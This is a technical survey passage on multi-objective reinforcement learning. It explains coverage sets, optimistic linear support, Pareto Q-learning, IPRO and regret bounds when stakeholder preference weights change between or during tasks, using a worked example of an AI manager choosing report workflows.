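To act under weights **w**, the agent computes **w** · **q** for every stored vector **q** and takes the action with the highest result. Barrett and Narayanan prove that this is optimal for every **w**. Once the weights are fixed, their rule reduces to the ordinary Bellman equation and converges just as fast. The reduction works because the agent can choose its best continuation separately in each possible next state, so the maximum of the sum equals the sum of the maxima.

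They tested the algorithm on a small grid world in which an agent brings two kinds of resource back to its base. On two squares, the agent has a 10% chance of being attacked, and if attacked it loses everything it is carrying. The algorithm found six optimal policies and the range of weights for which each is best. The policies range from fetching one resource by a safe detour to fetching both by going straight through the dangerous squares.

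Barrett and Narayanan wrote that the agent could change the weights at run time "without having to do any relearning", 17 years before Masters and colleagues asserted that policy sets fail when weights shift online. With a complete coverage set, changing the weights requires only a new multiplication, as long as the stakeholder uses a weighted sum and the environment stays the same. The algorithm also needs the transition probabilities, although Barrett and Narayanan note that the same idea works with some methods that learn from experience.

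### Optimistic linear support

A designer can get the same set by running an ordinary single-objective algorithm many times with different weights. There are infinitely many weight vectors, and Roijers and colleagues wrote in their survey that covering them all in a finite number of runs would be a "nontrivial result". Optimistic linear support achieves this by choosing the weights for each run carefully. Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva describe the procedure in *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy Transfer* (2022).

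The algorithm keeps a queue of weight vectors to try, starting with the extreme weights, which put all the weight on one objective. It repeatedly takes the most promising weights from the queue, trains a policy for them and records the policy's value vector. If the vector is new, the algorithm computes the corner weights, at which the best stored policy changes, and adds the new ones to the queue. It stops when the queue is empty.

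Corner weights are enough because, by a 1988 theorem by Cheng, if the stored set falls short of the optimum anywhere, it falls furthest short at a corner weight. With two objectives, each policy's total is a straight line on a graph with the weight on the horizontal axis. The best attainable total is the upper edge of all these lines, so it can only be straight or bend upward. Between two neighbouring corners, the best stored total is a single straight line, so the gap between it and the best attainable total is largest at one of the corners.

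The search is short if the stakeholder ignores speed. The remaining values are (0.9, 0.4) for A, (0.4, 0.5) for B, (0.2, 0.95) for C and (0.5, 0.6) for D.

| Run | Weights (cost, quality) | Best route | Its total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | A | 0.90 | store A |
| 2 | (0, 1) | C | 0.95 | store C, add the corner weight |
| 3 | (0.44, 0.56) | A and C tie | 0.62 | nothing new, queue empty |

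The corner weight is where A and C have the same total. If w is the weight on cost, this means 0.9w + 0.4(1 − w) = 0.2w + 0.95(1 − w), which gives w = 0.44 and a total of 0.62 for both. At these weights D scores 0.556 and B scores 0.456. No route beats 0.62, so by Cheng's theorem no route beats the better of A and C under any other weights, and three training runs were enough to find the best route for every weight vector.

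The algorithm is called "optimistic" because it orders the queue by the greatest possible improvement at each corner and tries the largest first. Before run 3, the only known limits are that no policy saves more than 0.9 on cost or scores above 0.95 on quality. A policy that achieved both would score 0.928 at the corner weight, so the greatest possible improvement there is 0.928 − 0.62 = 0.308. A designer who can tolerate a small loss can stop as soon as no corner has a possible improvement larger than that loss.

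If speed counts again, the search takes seven runs: three at the extreme weights, which yield A, B and C, and four at corner weights, which yield nothing new. In general, the number of runs grows in proportion to the size of the coverage set plus the number of corner weights. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) uses a version with neural networks to find policies for changing how parts of a power grid connect to one another.

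### Combining stored policies

So far, the manager has selected one stored policy and followed it to the end. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, showed how to get more out of the same set. For each policy i, the agent stores a vector **Q**ᵢ(s, a), the expected total for each objective if it takes action a in state s and follows policy i from then on. When new weights arrive, the agent can rate every action by every stored policy with a simple multiplication. Generalised policy improvement then takes the action with the highest rating from any of them:

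π(s) = the action a that maximises maxᵢ **w** · **Q**ᵢ(s, a)

The agent repeats this comparison in each state, so it may take one action from one policy and the next from another.

Barreto and colleagues proved that, with exact values, the combined policy does at least as well from every state as whichever stored policy is best from that state. It can do better than any single stored policy if different ones are best in different states. In 2022, Alegre and colleagues tested this on Deep Sea Treasure, the submarine problem, and found that combining three trained policies recovered the whole coverage set. They also proved that if the stored policies already form a coverage set, the combined policy is optimal for every weight vector.

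Real agents only have estimates of these values. If every estimate is within ε of the true value, the combined policy can fall short of the best stored policy by at most 2ε/(1 − γ). An error of 0.01 can reduce the value by up to 0.2 when γ = 0.9, and by up to 2 when γ = 0.99. In this report's example, even a loss of 0.2 would exceed the 0.15 difference between the best and worst routes under the stakeholder's second set of weights. These figures are worst cases, and Barreto and colleagues note that the same penalty applies when an agent improves a single policy using approximate values.

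An incomplete set comes with a guarantee too. Alegre, Bazzan and colleagues (2023), in *Sample-Efficient Multi-Objective Learning via Generalized Policy Improvement Prioritization*, give this limit on the loss compared with the optimal policy for the new weights:

loss ≤ 2/(1 − γ) × (r_max × distance from **w** to the nearest trained weights + δ)

Here r_max is the greatest length of any reward vector, and δ is the largest amount by which a stored policy falls short of the optimum for its own weights. Training on more weight vectors shrinks the distance, but only better training shrinks δ.

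Optimistic linear support can also go wrong when policies are poorly trained, because it treats each policy it receives as the best one for its weights. With only 4,000 learning steps per run in the 2023 paper's Deep Sea Treasure experiment, it settled on a suboptimal set, while the paper's new algorithm, GPI-LS, reached almost zero loss. GPI-LS ranks corner weights by the gain that generalised policy improvement guarantees there, not by an optimistic estimate, and it can return to weights whose policies are not fully trained.

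In the 2022 paper, the researchers tested the effect of changing weights on a simulated robotic arm. After training, they drew new weights at random every 10,000 steps and let the agents respond without further training. The policies from optimistic linear support, combined by generalised policy improvement, always matched or outperformed the competing methods. A standard agent that had to relearn after each change struggled to adapt quickly enough.

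### Pareto Q-learning and the need for a target

The methods above leave out route D. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning using Sets of Pareto Dominating Policies* (Van Moffaert and Nowé, 2014) presents Pareto Q-learning, which is designed to find the whole front of deterministic policies, including those in dents. It builds on Q-learning, in which an agent, after each action, moves its estimate of that action's value towards the reward it received plus the estimated value of the next state.

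When the agent updates a set of vectors, it is unclear which old vector should move towards which new one. The sets also keep changing, because new vectors appear and others become dominated. Van Moffaert and Nowé avoid this matching problem by storing each action's average immediate reward vector separately from the current set of non-dominated vectors in the next state. When the agent needs the totals, it discounts each vector in the set and adds the average reward vector. The update otherwise resembles convex hull value iteration, but it deletes only dominated vectors.

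The resulting set is harder to use than a weighted sum. An agent with a weighted sum can take the action with the highest total in each state, but an agent with a Pareto front has several actions to choose from, and choosing freely among them can produce a dominated policy. In White's example, none of the actions, with rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1), dominates another, but always taking (1, 1) is worse on both objectives than alternating between the other two.

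The agent must therefore choose a target value vector at the start and update it as it acts. In an example from Van Moffaert and Nowé, the first action earns (0.2, 0) and leads to three further actions worth (0.9, 0.5), (2.0, 0.4) and (0, 0.6). If the target is (2.2, 0.4), the agent subtracts the first reward, which leaves (2.0, 0.4), and takes the second of the three actions. With discounting, it also divides the remainder by γ. If chance or incomplete learning prevents an exact match, it takes the action whose vector is closest to the remaining target.

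Van Moffaert and Nowé compared Pareto Q-learning with simpler methods on a version of Deep Sea Treasure whose front has ten policies and several concave regions. Ten agents trained on weighted sums, with evenly spaced weights, found only two of the ten policies, the ones that fetch the nearest and the most distant treasure. Pareto Q-learning was slower at first but overtook all the simpler methods, and one version found the entire front. It only works for tasks that end, and Van Moffaert and Nowé argue informally that it converges but don't prove it.

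### Searching the front with IPRO

Röpke and colleagues handle the dents in the Pareto front differently. Their algorithm, Iterated Pareto Referent Optimisation (IPRO), finds one policy at a time, as optimistic linear support does, but searches over value vectors instead of weights.

IPRO first optimises each objective separately, which gives a box that must contain the whole front. It then picks a point in the box, called the referent, and passes it to a subroutine called a Pareto oracle. The oracle looks for a policy that beats the referent on every objective and that no other policy beats on every objective. If it finds one, IPRO rules out two regions: everything the new policy dominates, which is not worth having, and everything better than the new policy on every objective, which can't exist. If the oracle finds nothing, IPRO rules out everything better than the referent on every objective.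 It repeats this until no undiscovered policy can differ from a known one by more than a chosen tolerance.

With only cost and quality as objectives and no randomisation, IPRO starts with A and C, the best route for each objective. The box runs from (0.2, 0.4) to (0.9, 0.95). IPRO queries the oracle for a route better than (0.2, 0.4) on both objectives, and the oracle returns D. Two rectangles remain, one between C and D and one between D and A. Queries in both find nothing, so the search ends with A, C and D. B is missing because D dominates it when speed doesn't count. Optimistic linear support never found D on the same problem.

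In practice, the oracle can be a learning algorithm that maximises a form of Chebyshev scalarisation measured from the referent. IPRO thus turns one multi-objective problem into a series of single-objective ones. Ropke (2026) develops this idea in a dissertation as a way to connect the two fields. The proof that IPRO converges assumes that the oracle works, but finding a deterministic policy with memory that dominates a given referent is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Röpke and colleagues therefore used neural networks without a guarantee and added a procedure that corrects earlier steps if a later result reveals an error.

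The experiments measured error as the distance between the most poorly covered policy on the front and the closest policy the algorithm had found. In Deep Sea Treasure, two versions of IPRO had an error of 0, while GPI-LS, which looks only for a coverage set, had an error of 5.2. GPI-LS did better in Minecart, a mining task with three objectives that was designed to have a front without dents. Its error there was 0.42, against 0.54 for the best version of IPRO. On a task with four objectives, the best version of IPRO had an error of 2.84 and GPI-LS had 8.5, but IPRO needed more experience because it learns its policies one after another.

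### Measuring the quality of a set

When two algorithms return different sets and neither is complete, researchers need a way to compare them. The most common measure is hypervolume, the size of the region that a set dominates, bounded below by a reference point that represents poor performance on every objective. For two objectives, this is an area. With (0, 0) as the reference point, routes A and C cover an area of 0.47 on cost and quality, and adding D raises it to 0.53.

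Expected utility instead measures what users would get on average. It takes the weighted total of the best policy in the set for each weight vector, then averages these totals over all the weights that users might have. If all weights on cost from 0 to 1 are equally likely, the set of A and C has an expected utility of 0.77. Adding D does not change this value, because D is never the best choice.

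The two measures can disagree about which set is better:

| Set | Hypervolume from (0, 0) | Hypervolume from (0.2, 0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 0.47 | 0 | 0.77 |
| A and D | 0.46 | 0.06 | 0.68 |

With the second reference point, A and C appear worthless, although a stakeholder with a weighted sum would never need any other policy. That point is the lower corner of IPRO's box, and Röpke and colleagues use such a corner as their reference point in practice. They acknowledge that this choice can distort the results, so they also report the maximum utility loss, which is the largest regret that any user in a chosen group would suffer. This is the most informative measure for a stakeholder who expects the weights to change, because a high average can hide a large loss under the new weights. It still depends on which utility functions the researchers include.

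### How the cost grows with the number of objectives

In the worst case, every deterministic policy is optimal for some weights. With 4 actions in each of 10 states, there are 4¹⁰ deterministic policies, or about a million. Barrett and Narayanan say that the actual number depends on the environment in a complicated way. The computation needed to find the policies rises steeply with the number of objectives, even if each set stays small. The slowest step in convex hull value iteration is combining two sets of n vectors. The simplest method takes on the order of n to the power 2⌊d/2⌋ operations, where d is the number of objectives and ⌊d/2⌋ is d/2 rounded down.

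Röpke and colleagues prove that IPRO takes at most kᵈ − (k − 1)ᵈ iterations when the tolerance divides the range of each of the d objectives into k steps. The table shows both quantities for sets of 10 vectors and a tolerance of one tenth of each range.

| Objectives | Operations to combine two hulls (order of magnitude) | Maximum iterations of IPRO |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 19 |
| 3 | 100 | 271 |
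| 4 | 10,000 | 3,439 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 40,951 |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 468,559 |

The columns aren't comparable, because an iteration of IPRO can involve training a policy, while a hull operation is simple arithmetic that the algorithm repeats at every update. Both columns give upper limits, and faster methods exist for hulls with two or three objectives. Barrett and Narayanan thought the extra work was unlikely to be a burden with five objectives or fewer, which covered nearly all the problems researchers were studying in 2008.

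Designers can reduce the computation by ruling out some weights in advance. Each such constraint, for example that quality must always count for at least as much as speed, cuts the work of computing a hull by about half on average. But the set may then lack a good policy for a stakeholder whose weights violate the constraint.

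## What is assumed fixed, and the loss when weights change between tasks

A manager with a coverage set can respond to new weights without further training, but only if the rest of the problem stays the same. Critics who say a method assumes fixed preferences may be referring to any of several parts of that problem, and a method may need only some of those parts to stay fixed.

### Four meanings of "fixed preferences"

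The complaint may be about an objective missing from the list. Suppose the client objects to the firm sending confidential figures to outside AI services. Confidentiality isn't one of the three objectives, so the value vectors of the four routes have no entry for it, and no choice of weights can account for it. The manager must first work out a confidentiality value for every route. Even then, all the stored routes may score badly on confidentiality, because nobody trained one for it.

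The form of the utility function may also change. A coverage set for weighted sums does not include route D, so a stakeholder who switches to a Chebyshev preference cannot choose it, even though the objectives stay the same.

A change in the weights alone is milder, since the list and the form stay the same. But the point at which the manager learns the weights still matters. The manager may learn them before training, between training and the start of a task, or during a task. If the stakeholder can't put the weights into numbers, the manager may never learn them.

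Hayes and colleagues sort multi-objective problems into six scenarios, mostly by when and how the user's preferences become known:

| Scenario | How preferences become known | What the agent should learn |
|---|---|---|
| Known utility function | The user states them before training | One policy |
| Interactive decision support | The agent asks the user during training | One policy |
| Unknown utility function | The user states them after training | A set of policies |
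| Decision support | The user picks a policy without stating them | A set of policies |
| Dynamic utility function | They change over time | A set of policies |
| Review and adjust | The user is unsure of them and may revise the choice before execution | A set of policies |

Their example of a dynamic utility function is a government that buys military equipment. A submarine can take more than ten years to build, and governments with other priorities may take office in the meantime. An agent could learn one policy and adapt it after every change, but it would perform poorly while it adapted. An agent that had already learned a suitable set of policies would avoid this. Hayes and colleagues add that changing plans can itself be expensive, because production lines cost money to start and stop. Value vectors that describe each plan from its beginning leave out this cost.

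Reviewing a policy can also reveal a missing objective. Hayes and colleagues imagine an agent that controls city traffic and treats pollution as a single objective. A map of the results shows high pollution around a school, so the designers split the objective in two, one for the city as a whole and one for sensitive places. This changes the decision process itself, so the agent may need a different set of policies.

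Policy sets also depend on the environment being stationary. Abdelfattah, Kasmarik and Hu (2023) point out in *A Robust Policy Bootstrapping Algorithm for Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* that methods with a policy set make this assumption, while methods with a single policy must optimise again after each change of preference. If the inexpensive AI workers doubled their prices, the stored value vector for route A would be wrong, and the manager could choose badly even with the right weights.

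### Kinds of weight shift

Weight shifts also differ in timing. If the weights shift between tasks, the manager has finished one report and not yet started the next, so the value vectors of the four routes still apply. When the shift comes during a task, the manager has already spent part of the budget and may have lost some options.

The stakeholder may announce the new weights or leave the manager to infer them from complaints. Even a complete coverage set doesn't prevent the loss from a hidden shift, because the manager has the right policy but keeps choosing by the old weights.

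Preferences can shift abruptly or gradually. *Dynamic and Distributed Routing in IoT Networks based on Multi-Objective Q-Learning* (Vaishnav, Donta and Magnússon, 2025) describes networks of small connected devices where priorities can reverse at once, because an emergency alert needs reliable delivery while routine monitoring should save battery. Fuel prices, an example from *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Abels, Roijers and colleagues, 2019), can rise gradually until a shorter journey is no longer worth the extra fuel. Gradual drift gives an agent more time to learn, but under a weighted sum the best policy still changes abruptly when the weights cross a switching point.

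Finally, a shift may involve only the original objectives or add a new one. Which of these happens depends partly on what the designers chose to measure. If they had recorded confidentiality from the start and given it a weight of 0, the client's objection would be an ordinary weight shift. This is a reason to measure more objectives than anyone currently cares about, though each extra one makes a complete policy set harder to compute.

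The easiest case is an announced change in weights between tasks that involves only known objectives. If policy sets fail whenever weights change online, they should fail in this case too.

### The argument that both approaches break

Masters and colleagues make their case in a few sentences, which amount to three premises and a conclusion:

1. A manager must balance several competing objectives, such as cost, latency and quality.
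2. The stakeholder can re-rank these objectives while the work is under way.
3. Weighted-sum methods and policy-set methods both fix the objectives in advance.
4. Therefore both break when the weights shift online.

The weak step in the argument is the inference from fixed objectives to failure when the weights change. Few people would dispute that managers face competing objectives or that clients change their minds. Masters and colleagues built such changes into MA-Gym, their simulator for AI managers, by letting the stakeholder update the weights during a run.

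"Objectives" can mean the list of things to measure or the weights given to them. Weighted-sum methods and policy-set methods both fix the list in advance, but this doesn't cause a loss when the weights change, because the list stays the same. A single policy trained on a weighted sum also fixes the weights, so it can perform worse when they change. Researchers compute policy sets so that someone can choose the weights later. Hayes and colleagues say of agents trained in this way that "they can simply switch policy to match the new user preferences".

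Barrett and Narayanan had already made a similar complaint in 2008. They wrote that earlier methods assumed the preference over rewards stayed fixed over time, whether those methods ranked the rewards in a fixed order, added them up with weights, or learned about each reward separately while following one policy. They presented convex hull value iteration as a way to drop this assumption. It is a policy-set method, and Masters and colleagues find the same assumption in policy sets.

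The table shows what each kind of method fixes before training and how it can respond to an announced shift between tasks.

| Method | List of objectives | Form of utility | Weights | Response to new weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One policy trained on a weighted sum | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Train again |
| Convex coverage set | Fixed | Weighted sum | Open | Choose another stored policy |
| Full Pareto front | Fixed | Open, if more is better | Open | Choose another stored policy |

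Masters and colleagues cite Van Moffaert and Nowé's Pareto Q-learning as their example of a policy-set method. That algorithm belongs in the bottom row because the stakeholder can pick a different target value vector from the same set for each report.

Their own formal model also allows for an agent that copes with changing weights. It includes the stakeholder's weights in the state, so a policy that can observe them can respond to a shift as it would to a worker falling ill. That doesn't mean anyone can train such a policy for a realistic workflow.

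A better argument for their conclusion is that a complete policy set may be as impractical for a large workflow as the "costly retraining" that Masters and colleagues want to avoid. The manager can create, split and reorder tasks and assign them to many workers, so the number of possible policies is enormous. If it can store only a few, it may have none that suits new weights.

Work on computer networks supports this more modest claim. Vaishnav and colleagues say existing routing methods typically assume static objectives and therefore adapt slowly. Heo (2025), in *Dynamic Preference Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Internet Network Management*, reports that agents trained under varying preferences generalised significantly better than agents trained under a static preference. Both papers describe a difference in degree. For a weighted sum, one can calculate how large the loss may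 be.

### The loss from keeping the old policy

Suppose the manager ignores the shift completely. Its policy π was the best one under the old weights **w**, and π′ is the best one under the new weights **w**′. Write Δ**w** for the change in the weights, **w**′ − **w**, and Δ**V** for the difference in value vectors, **V**(π′) − **V**(π). The regret for each task is then

**w**′ · Δ**V** = **w** · Δ**V** + Δ**w** · Δ**V**

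The term **w** · Δ**V** compares the two policies under the old weights. It can't be positive, because π was the best policy then. Dropping it gives

regret ≤ Δ**w** · Δ**V**

The regret is at most the change in the weights times the difference in the value vectors.

When the stakeholder moves from (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) to (0.2, 0.2, 0.6), the weights change by (−0.4, 0, 0.4). The best route changes from A to C, and C's value vector minus A's is (−0.7, −0.2, 0.55). The bound is therefore

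(−0.4)(−0.7) + 0 × (−0.2) + 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.28 + 0.22 = 0.50

The actual regret is much smaller. Under the new weights C scores 0.67 and A scores 0.52, so keeping A loses 0.15 per report. The difference of 0.35 from the earlier figure is A's lead over C under the old weights, 0.72 against 0.37. The change in weights has to cancel this lead before keeping A reduces the score relative to C.

The next table repeats the calculation for shifts of different sizes. The manager always starts with route A and the weights (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), and the weight on speed stays at 0.2.

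| New weight on quality | Best route | Regret from keeping A | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | A | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | C | 0.025 | 0.375 |
| 0.60 | C | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | C | 0.275 | 0.625 |
| 0.80 | C | 0.40 | 0.75 |

In the top row, quality has overtaken cost, yet a manager who keeps A loses nothing, so a re-ranking can be harmless. A change in weights can also cause a loss when the ranking stays the same. If the weight on quality rises from 0.45 to 0.55, quality stays first and cost second, but a manager who keeps A loses about 0.09 per report.

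The table also weakens the warning that a minute change in the weights can call for a completely different policy. The best route changes from A to C at the switching point of 0.48, but the two routes have the same total there, and regret grows steadily from 0 as the weights move further. A manager who notices a small shift past that point late therefore loses little, however different the two reports would be.

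To use the exact bound, the manager needs the value vector of the new best policy, which it may not have. A cruder bound multiplies the sum of the absolute weight changes by the largest difference between the two policies on any objective. In the example, that gives 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. If the manager knows only that every score lies between 0 and 1, it can still bound the regret at 0.8.

A looser limit holds for other utility functions. If a shift changes the utility of every policy by at most δ, the old policy can lose at most δ and the new best one can gain at most δ, so the regret of keeping the old policy can't exceed 2δ. Strict rankings have no such limit, because a slight shift that moves quality above cost makes the stakeholder prefer even a small gain in quality to any saving.

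These limits apply to one task, and the loss adds up over repeated tasks. A firm that kept using route A after the weights shifted to (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) would lose 0.15 per report, or 15 over a hundred reports.

### Storing old policies and improving them

Natarajan and Tadepalli (2005), in *Dynamic Preferences in Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a way to stop this growth without computing a complete set in advance. Their agent builds the set as the weights change. Abels and colleagues give the rule:

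1. When the weights change, store the current policy together with its value vector.
2. Multiply every stored value vector by the new weights.
3. Start from the policy with the highest total and continue learning under the new weights.

The agent keeps its estimates as vectors, so it can recalculate them for the new weights instead of starting from scratch. Like a coverage set, the method relies on a few policies being enough for all possible weights.

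In the report example, suppose the manager has enough time after each shift to learn the best route.

| Weights (cost, speed, quality) | Starting policy | Regret per report at first | Route learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | None | Not applicable | A |
| (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) | A | 0.15 | C |
| (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) | A | 0.16 | B |
| (0.3, 0.2, 0.5) | C | 0 | None needed |

After learning three routes, the manager has a complete coverage set, and no later change in the weights can cause a loss. The tradeoff is that its reports are worse while it learns. If the stakeholder had never cared about speed, the manager would never have spent time on route B.

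Natarajan and Tadepalli tested the method on a network routing problem and a version of Buridan's ass, in which an animal stands between two piles of food. In both, a small number of stored policies covered the possible weights well. Abels and colleagues object that the Buridan problem has too few states to represent complex real tasks. The original method keeps its values in a table, which isn't feasible when the agent's input is camera images, so Abels and colleagues replaced the table with a neural network that takes the weights as an input.

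Researchers disagree about whether an agent should learn its policies in advance. Abels and colleagues consider this inadequate when weights change over time, because the agent spends a long time preparing for weights that may never occur. Hayes and colleagues recommend it because the agent then avoids a period of poor behaviour after each change. The disagreement is about whether the agent's performance during training matters. An agent that can practise in a cheap simulator loses little by preparing for every possible set of weights. If it can learn only by producing reports for paying clients, those clients get worse reports while it prepares.

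Abdelfattah and colleagues divide the possible weights into regions and develop one "steppingstone" policy for each. They choose each policy for stable behaviour across its region rather than for the highest score at a single set of weights. When the preferences or the environment change, the agent starts from the policy for the relevant region and specialises it. In their experiments, this approach clearly outperformed two existing methods when the environment was changing and did about as well when it wasn't.

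### Weights chosen by an adversary

None of this limits how much an agent can lose while it learns, and a stakeholder could keep choosing weights for which it is unprepared. *Accommodating Picky Customers* (Wu, Braverman and Yang, 2020) proves a limit on the total loss that holds for any sequence of weights, even one an adversary chooses to make the loss as large as possible. Its example is a self-driving car whose next passenger may want a gentle ride or fast acceleration.

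The adversary reveals a weight vector before each task, and the agent then acts for a fixed number of steps, H. The agent knows the vector reward for every action in every state, but it has to learn the transition probabilities, which never change. The total regret over T tasks is

regret(T) = sum over all tasks of (best attainable utility − utility of the agent's policy), both under that task's weights

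This standard is demanding because it compares the agent with an ideal agent that uses the best policy for each new weight vector. Much of the theory of changing rewards uses an easier comparison, with the one fixed policy that would have done best over the whole sequence. Suppose the firm's clients alternate between the weights (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.2, 0.6). The best fixed choice is route A, which loses nothing on one kind of report and 0.15 on the other. An agent that matched route A would have no regret by the easier standard, but by the stricter one it would keep losing an average of 0.075 per report. Wu and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulated random environment, where the regret of the best fixed policy grew linearly.

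Their algorithm avoids this by learning about the environment instead of about any particular weights. Before each task, it does the following:

1. It estimates the transition probabilities from everything it has seen so far.
2. It gives each action in each state a bonus, which shrinks as the agent tries that action more often.
3. It receives the weights and computes the best policy for the weighted reward plus the bonus.
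4. It follows this policy and adds the new observations to its records.

The bonuses are large enough that, with high probability, the agent never underestimates the best attainable value, whatever the weights. Its regret on a task is then no more than the bonuses it has added. Those bonuses shrink as experience accumulates, and what the agent learns while serving one passenger helps it to serve the next. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, an improved version of the algorithm has a total regret of at most

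√(min(d, |S|) × H² × |S| × |A| × T)

where d is the number of objectives, |S| the number of states and |A| the number of actions. The total keeps rising, but only with the square root of T, so the average regret per task falls towards 0. Wu and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on this rate in the worst case. With one objective the formula reduces to the known rate for ordinary reinforcement learning. Letting an adversary choose the weights for three objectives multiplies it by about 1.7, the square root of 3.

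The guarantee is informative only after many tasks. With 10 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and 3 objectives, the formula gives an average regret of 1 per task after 12,000 tasks, on a scale where the best possible total is 10. After 120 tasks it gives 10, which is uninformative because no policy can lose more than that. The omitted constants would change these figures, but a firm that writes a few hundred reports a year could not rely on the guarantee alone.

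Wu and colleagues extend the result to other ways of combining objectives, provided the combined reward is bounded and varies smoothly with the weights. The agent must still combine the objectives at each step and add up the results, so the guarantee doesn't cover a stakeholder who applies Chebyshev scalarisation to the finished report.

They also study an agent that explores before it knows any weights. It goes wherever it has the least experience, then stops collecting data, and must afterwards be able to compute a policy within ε of the best for any weights. The number of practice tasks it needs is at most about

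min(d, |S|) × H³ × |S| × |A| / ε²

so halving the permitted loss takes four times as much practice. This agent prepares for every weight vector as a coverage set does, but it stores knowledge of the environment instead of finished policies. When the weights arrive it has to compute, but it needs no new experience.

### Weights that follow a known cycle

Changing weights can cause regret even when no adversary chooses them. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Using Routed Ensembles and Trajectory Attribution*, Zhang, Xiong and Zhang (2026) prove a lower bound on regret for weights that rotate through the objectives in a fixed order. Each task puts all the weight on the next objective in the order, and the cycle restarts after the last one.

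The environment has a separate branch for each objective. The agent first chooses a branch, then makes a single choice between two options within it. One option succeeds with probability ½ and the other slightly more often, but the agent doesn't know which is which. A success earns reward only for that branch's objective, and the agent collects the same reward again at every remaining step. The agent learns nothing about one branch from experience in another.

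With d objectives and T tasks, each objective comes up about T/d times. Telling two similar options apart over that many attempts costs on the order of √(T/d) in the worst case. There are d such problems, and each mistake costs the agent for about H steps, so the total regret is at least on the order of

H × d × √(T/d) = H√(dT)

The agent could still suffer this loss if it knew the whole sequence of weights in advance, because it would still have to learn about the branches. An agent with a single objective would face the same difficulty if it had to go through all of them. The result therefore shows that separate skills take separate practice, while the lower bound of Wu and colleagues shows an additional loss when an adversary controls the weights. Neither result implies that the agent will keep incurring loss on a particular task forever. In the cycling example, Zhang and colleagues make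 the two options more alike as T grows, so the agent never has enough attempts to be sure which is better. If the difference is fixed, an agent can eventually learn all the right choices and switch between them without loss.

Most tasks fall between complete separation and complete overlap. Zhang and colleagues measure this with a conflict coefficient, Γ, which compares how often each policy in a small basis set visits each state-action pair with the average for the set. Γ is 0 if all the policies behave alike and reaches its maximum, the number of policies minus 1, if they have no state-action pairs in common. Their upper bound on regret grows with √((1 + Γ)T) and with a factor for how hard the environment is to explore.

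This upper limit rests on strong assumptions. For any weights, the best policy must visit states and actions in the same proportions as some mixture of the basis policies. Every policy the agent uses while learning must also be such a mixture, and each basis policy must get a minimum share. An agent in the branching environment breaks the mixture condition when it tries a worse option, because no basis policy ever takes one. The upper limit therefore doesn't cover the learning mistakes that produce the lower limit, although Zhang and colleagues describe the two limits as nearly matching.

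The assumption about the best policies may hold only roughly in practice. On a simulated hopping robot, the average mismatch was 0.443 with 3 basis policies and still 0.231 with 15. In a problem small enough to represent as a table, it fell from 0.186 with 3 policies to almost 0 with 21.

Zhang and colleagues also built a practical algorithm, and they say the limits don't directly apply to it. Like Natarajan and Tadepalli's agent, it keeps a few policies and uses the one with the highest expected total under the current weights. It then updates each policy only with the experience assigned to that policy. Across simulated robotics and control tasks, it performed 4.3% better on average than the comparison methods.

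## When the weights change in the middle of a task

In the methods discussed so far, the agent learns the weights before each task begins. If a client complains when the report is half written, the manager has already spent part of the budget and made choices it can't take back. It can then do badly even if it has a perfect policy set and learns the new weights immediately.

Suppose a report takes two steps and the stakeholder counts only cost saving and quality. The manager can begin with a template or with deep research. After a template it can finish cheaply, for a total of (0.9, 0.4), or carefully, for (0.3, 0.6). Deep research leads to (0.2, 0.95). Under the starting weights of (0.7, 0.3), the template with a cheap finish scores 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75 and research scores only 0.425, so the manager begins with the template. After the first step the stakeholder changes the weights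 to (0.2, 0.8). The cheap finish now scores 0.50 and the careful one 0.54, while beginning with deep research would have scored 0.80.

### Steps that cannot be undone

The convex coverage set for this task contains two policies, the template with a cheap finish and deep research. The second is the best policy for the new weights, so nothing is missing from the set. But that policy starts with a step the manager can no longer take. Under the new weights, the regret for the whole task has two parts:

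regret = (best total from the start − best total from here) + (best total from here − total obtained)

A manager that ignores the shift and finishes cheaply has a regret of 0.30. Responding to the shift recovers 0.04 of this. No method that waits for the new weights can recover the other 0.26, even if it retrains instantly, so this loss is not an argument against policy sets in particular. The loss also makes reported regret depend on when researchers start measuring. A manager that takes the careful finish has no regret measured from the moment of the shift, but 0.26 measured from the start of the task.

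The first part, the irreversible loss, depends on how much the manager can still undo. If it could discard the template, do the research and lose only another 0.1 of cost saving, it would end with (0.1, 0.95), which scores 0.78. The irreversible loss would be 0.02.

### States a policy has never visited

The careful finish is easy to find in a two-step task, but in a longer one the manager may not know what to do with a half-finished template under the new weights. Hayes and colleagues define coverage sets by how policies perform from the start of a task, so a policy can be included without ever reaching a particular state. The research policy never encounters a template, so it isn't trained to handle one and might order interviews that the remaining budget can't cover.

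This problem does not arise with an exact policy that is optimal in every state. Convex hull value iteration provides one because it stores a separate set of vectors for each state. In the state "template chosen", the set contains both (0.9, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.6), and the manager switches to the careful finish when the weight on saving falls below 0.25. Optimistic linear support does not guarantee this if each of its training runs only has to do well from the start. Generalised policy improvement has a guarantee from every state, but only relative to what the stored policies would do from there, so it helps little if they would all do badly.

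With neural networks, researchers have to test whether a policy performs well in such states. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* describes a trial in which an agent that receives the weights as an input plays a game of dropping and rotating pieces. For the first 500 steps of a 1,000-step episode, the weights rewarded dropping pieces quickly and making combinations, and after that they rewarded only rotation. The agent began to rotate pieces much more often after a small delay, which the researchers attribute to a network layer that carries over information from earlier steps. They assessed this by eye in a single episode. A player can start rotating pieces at any time, so the trial provides little evidence about tasks in which early steps rule out later ones.

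### Rewards already earned

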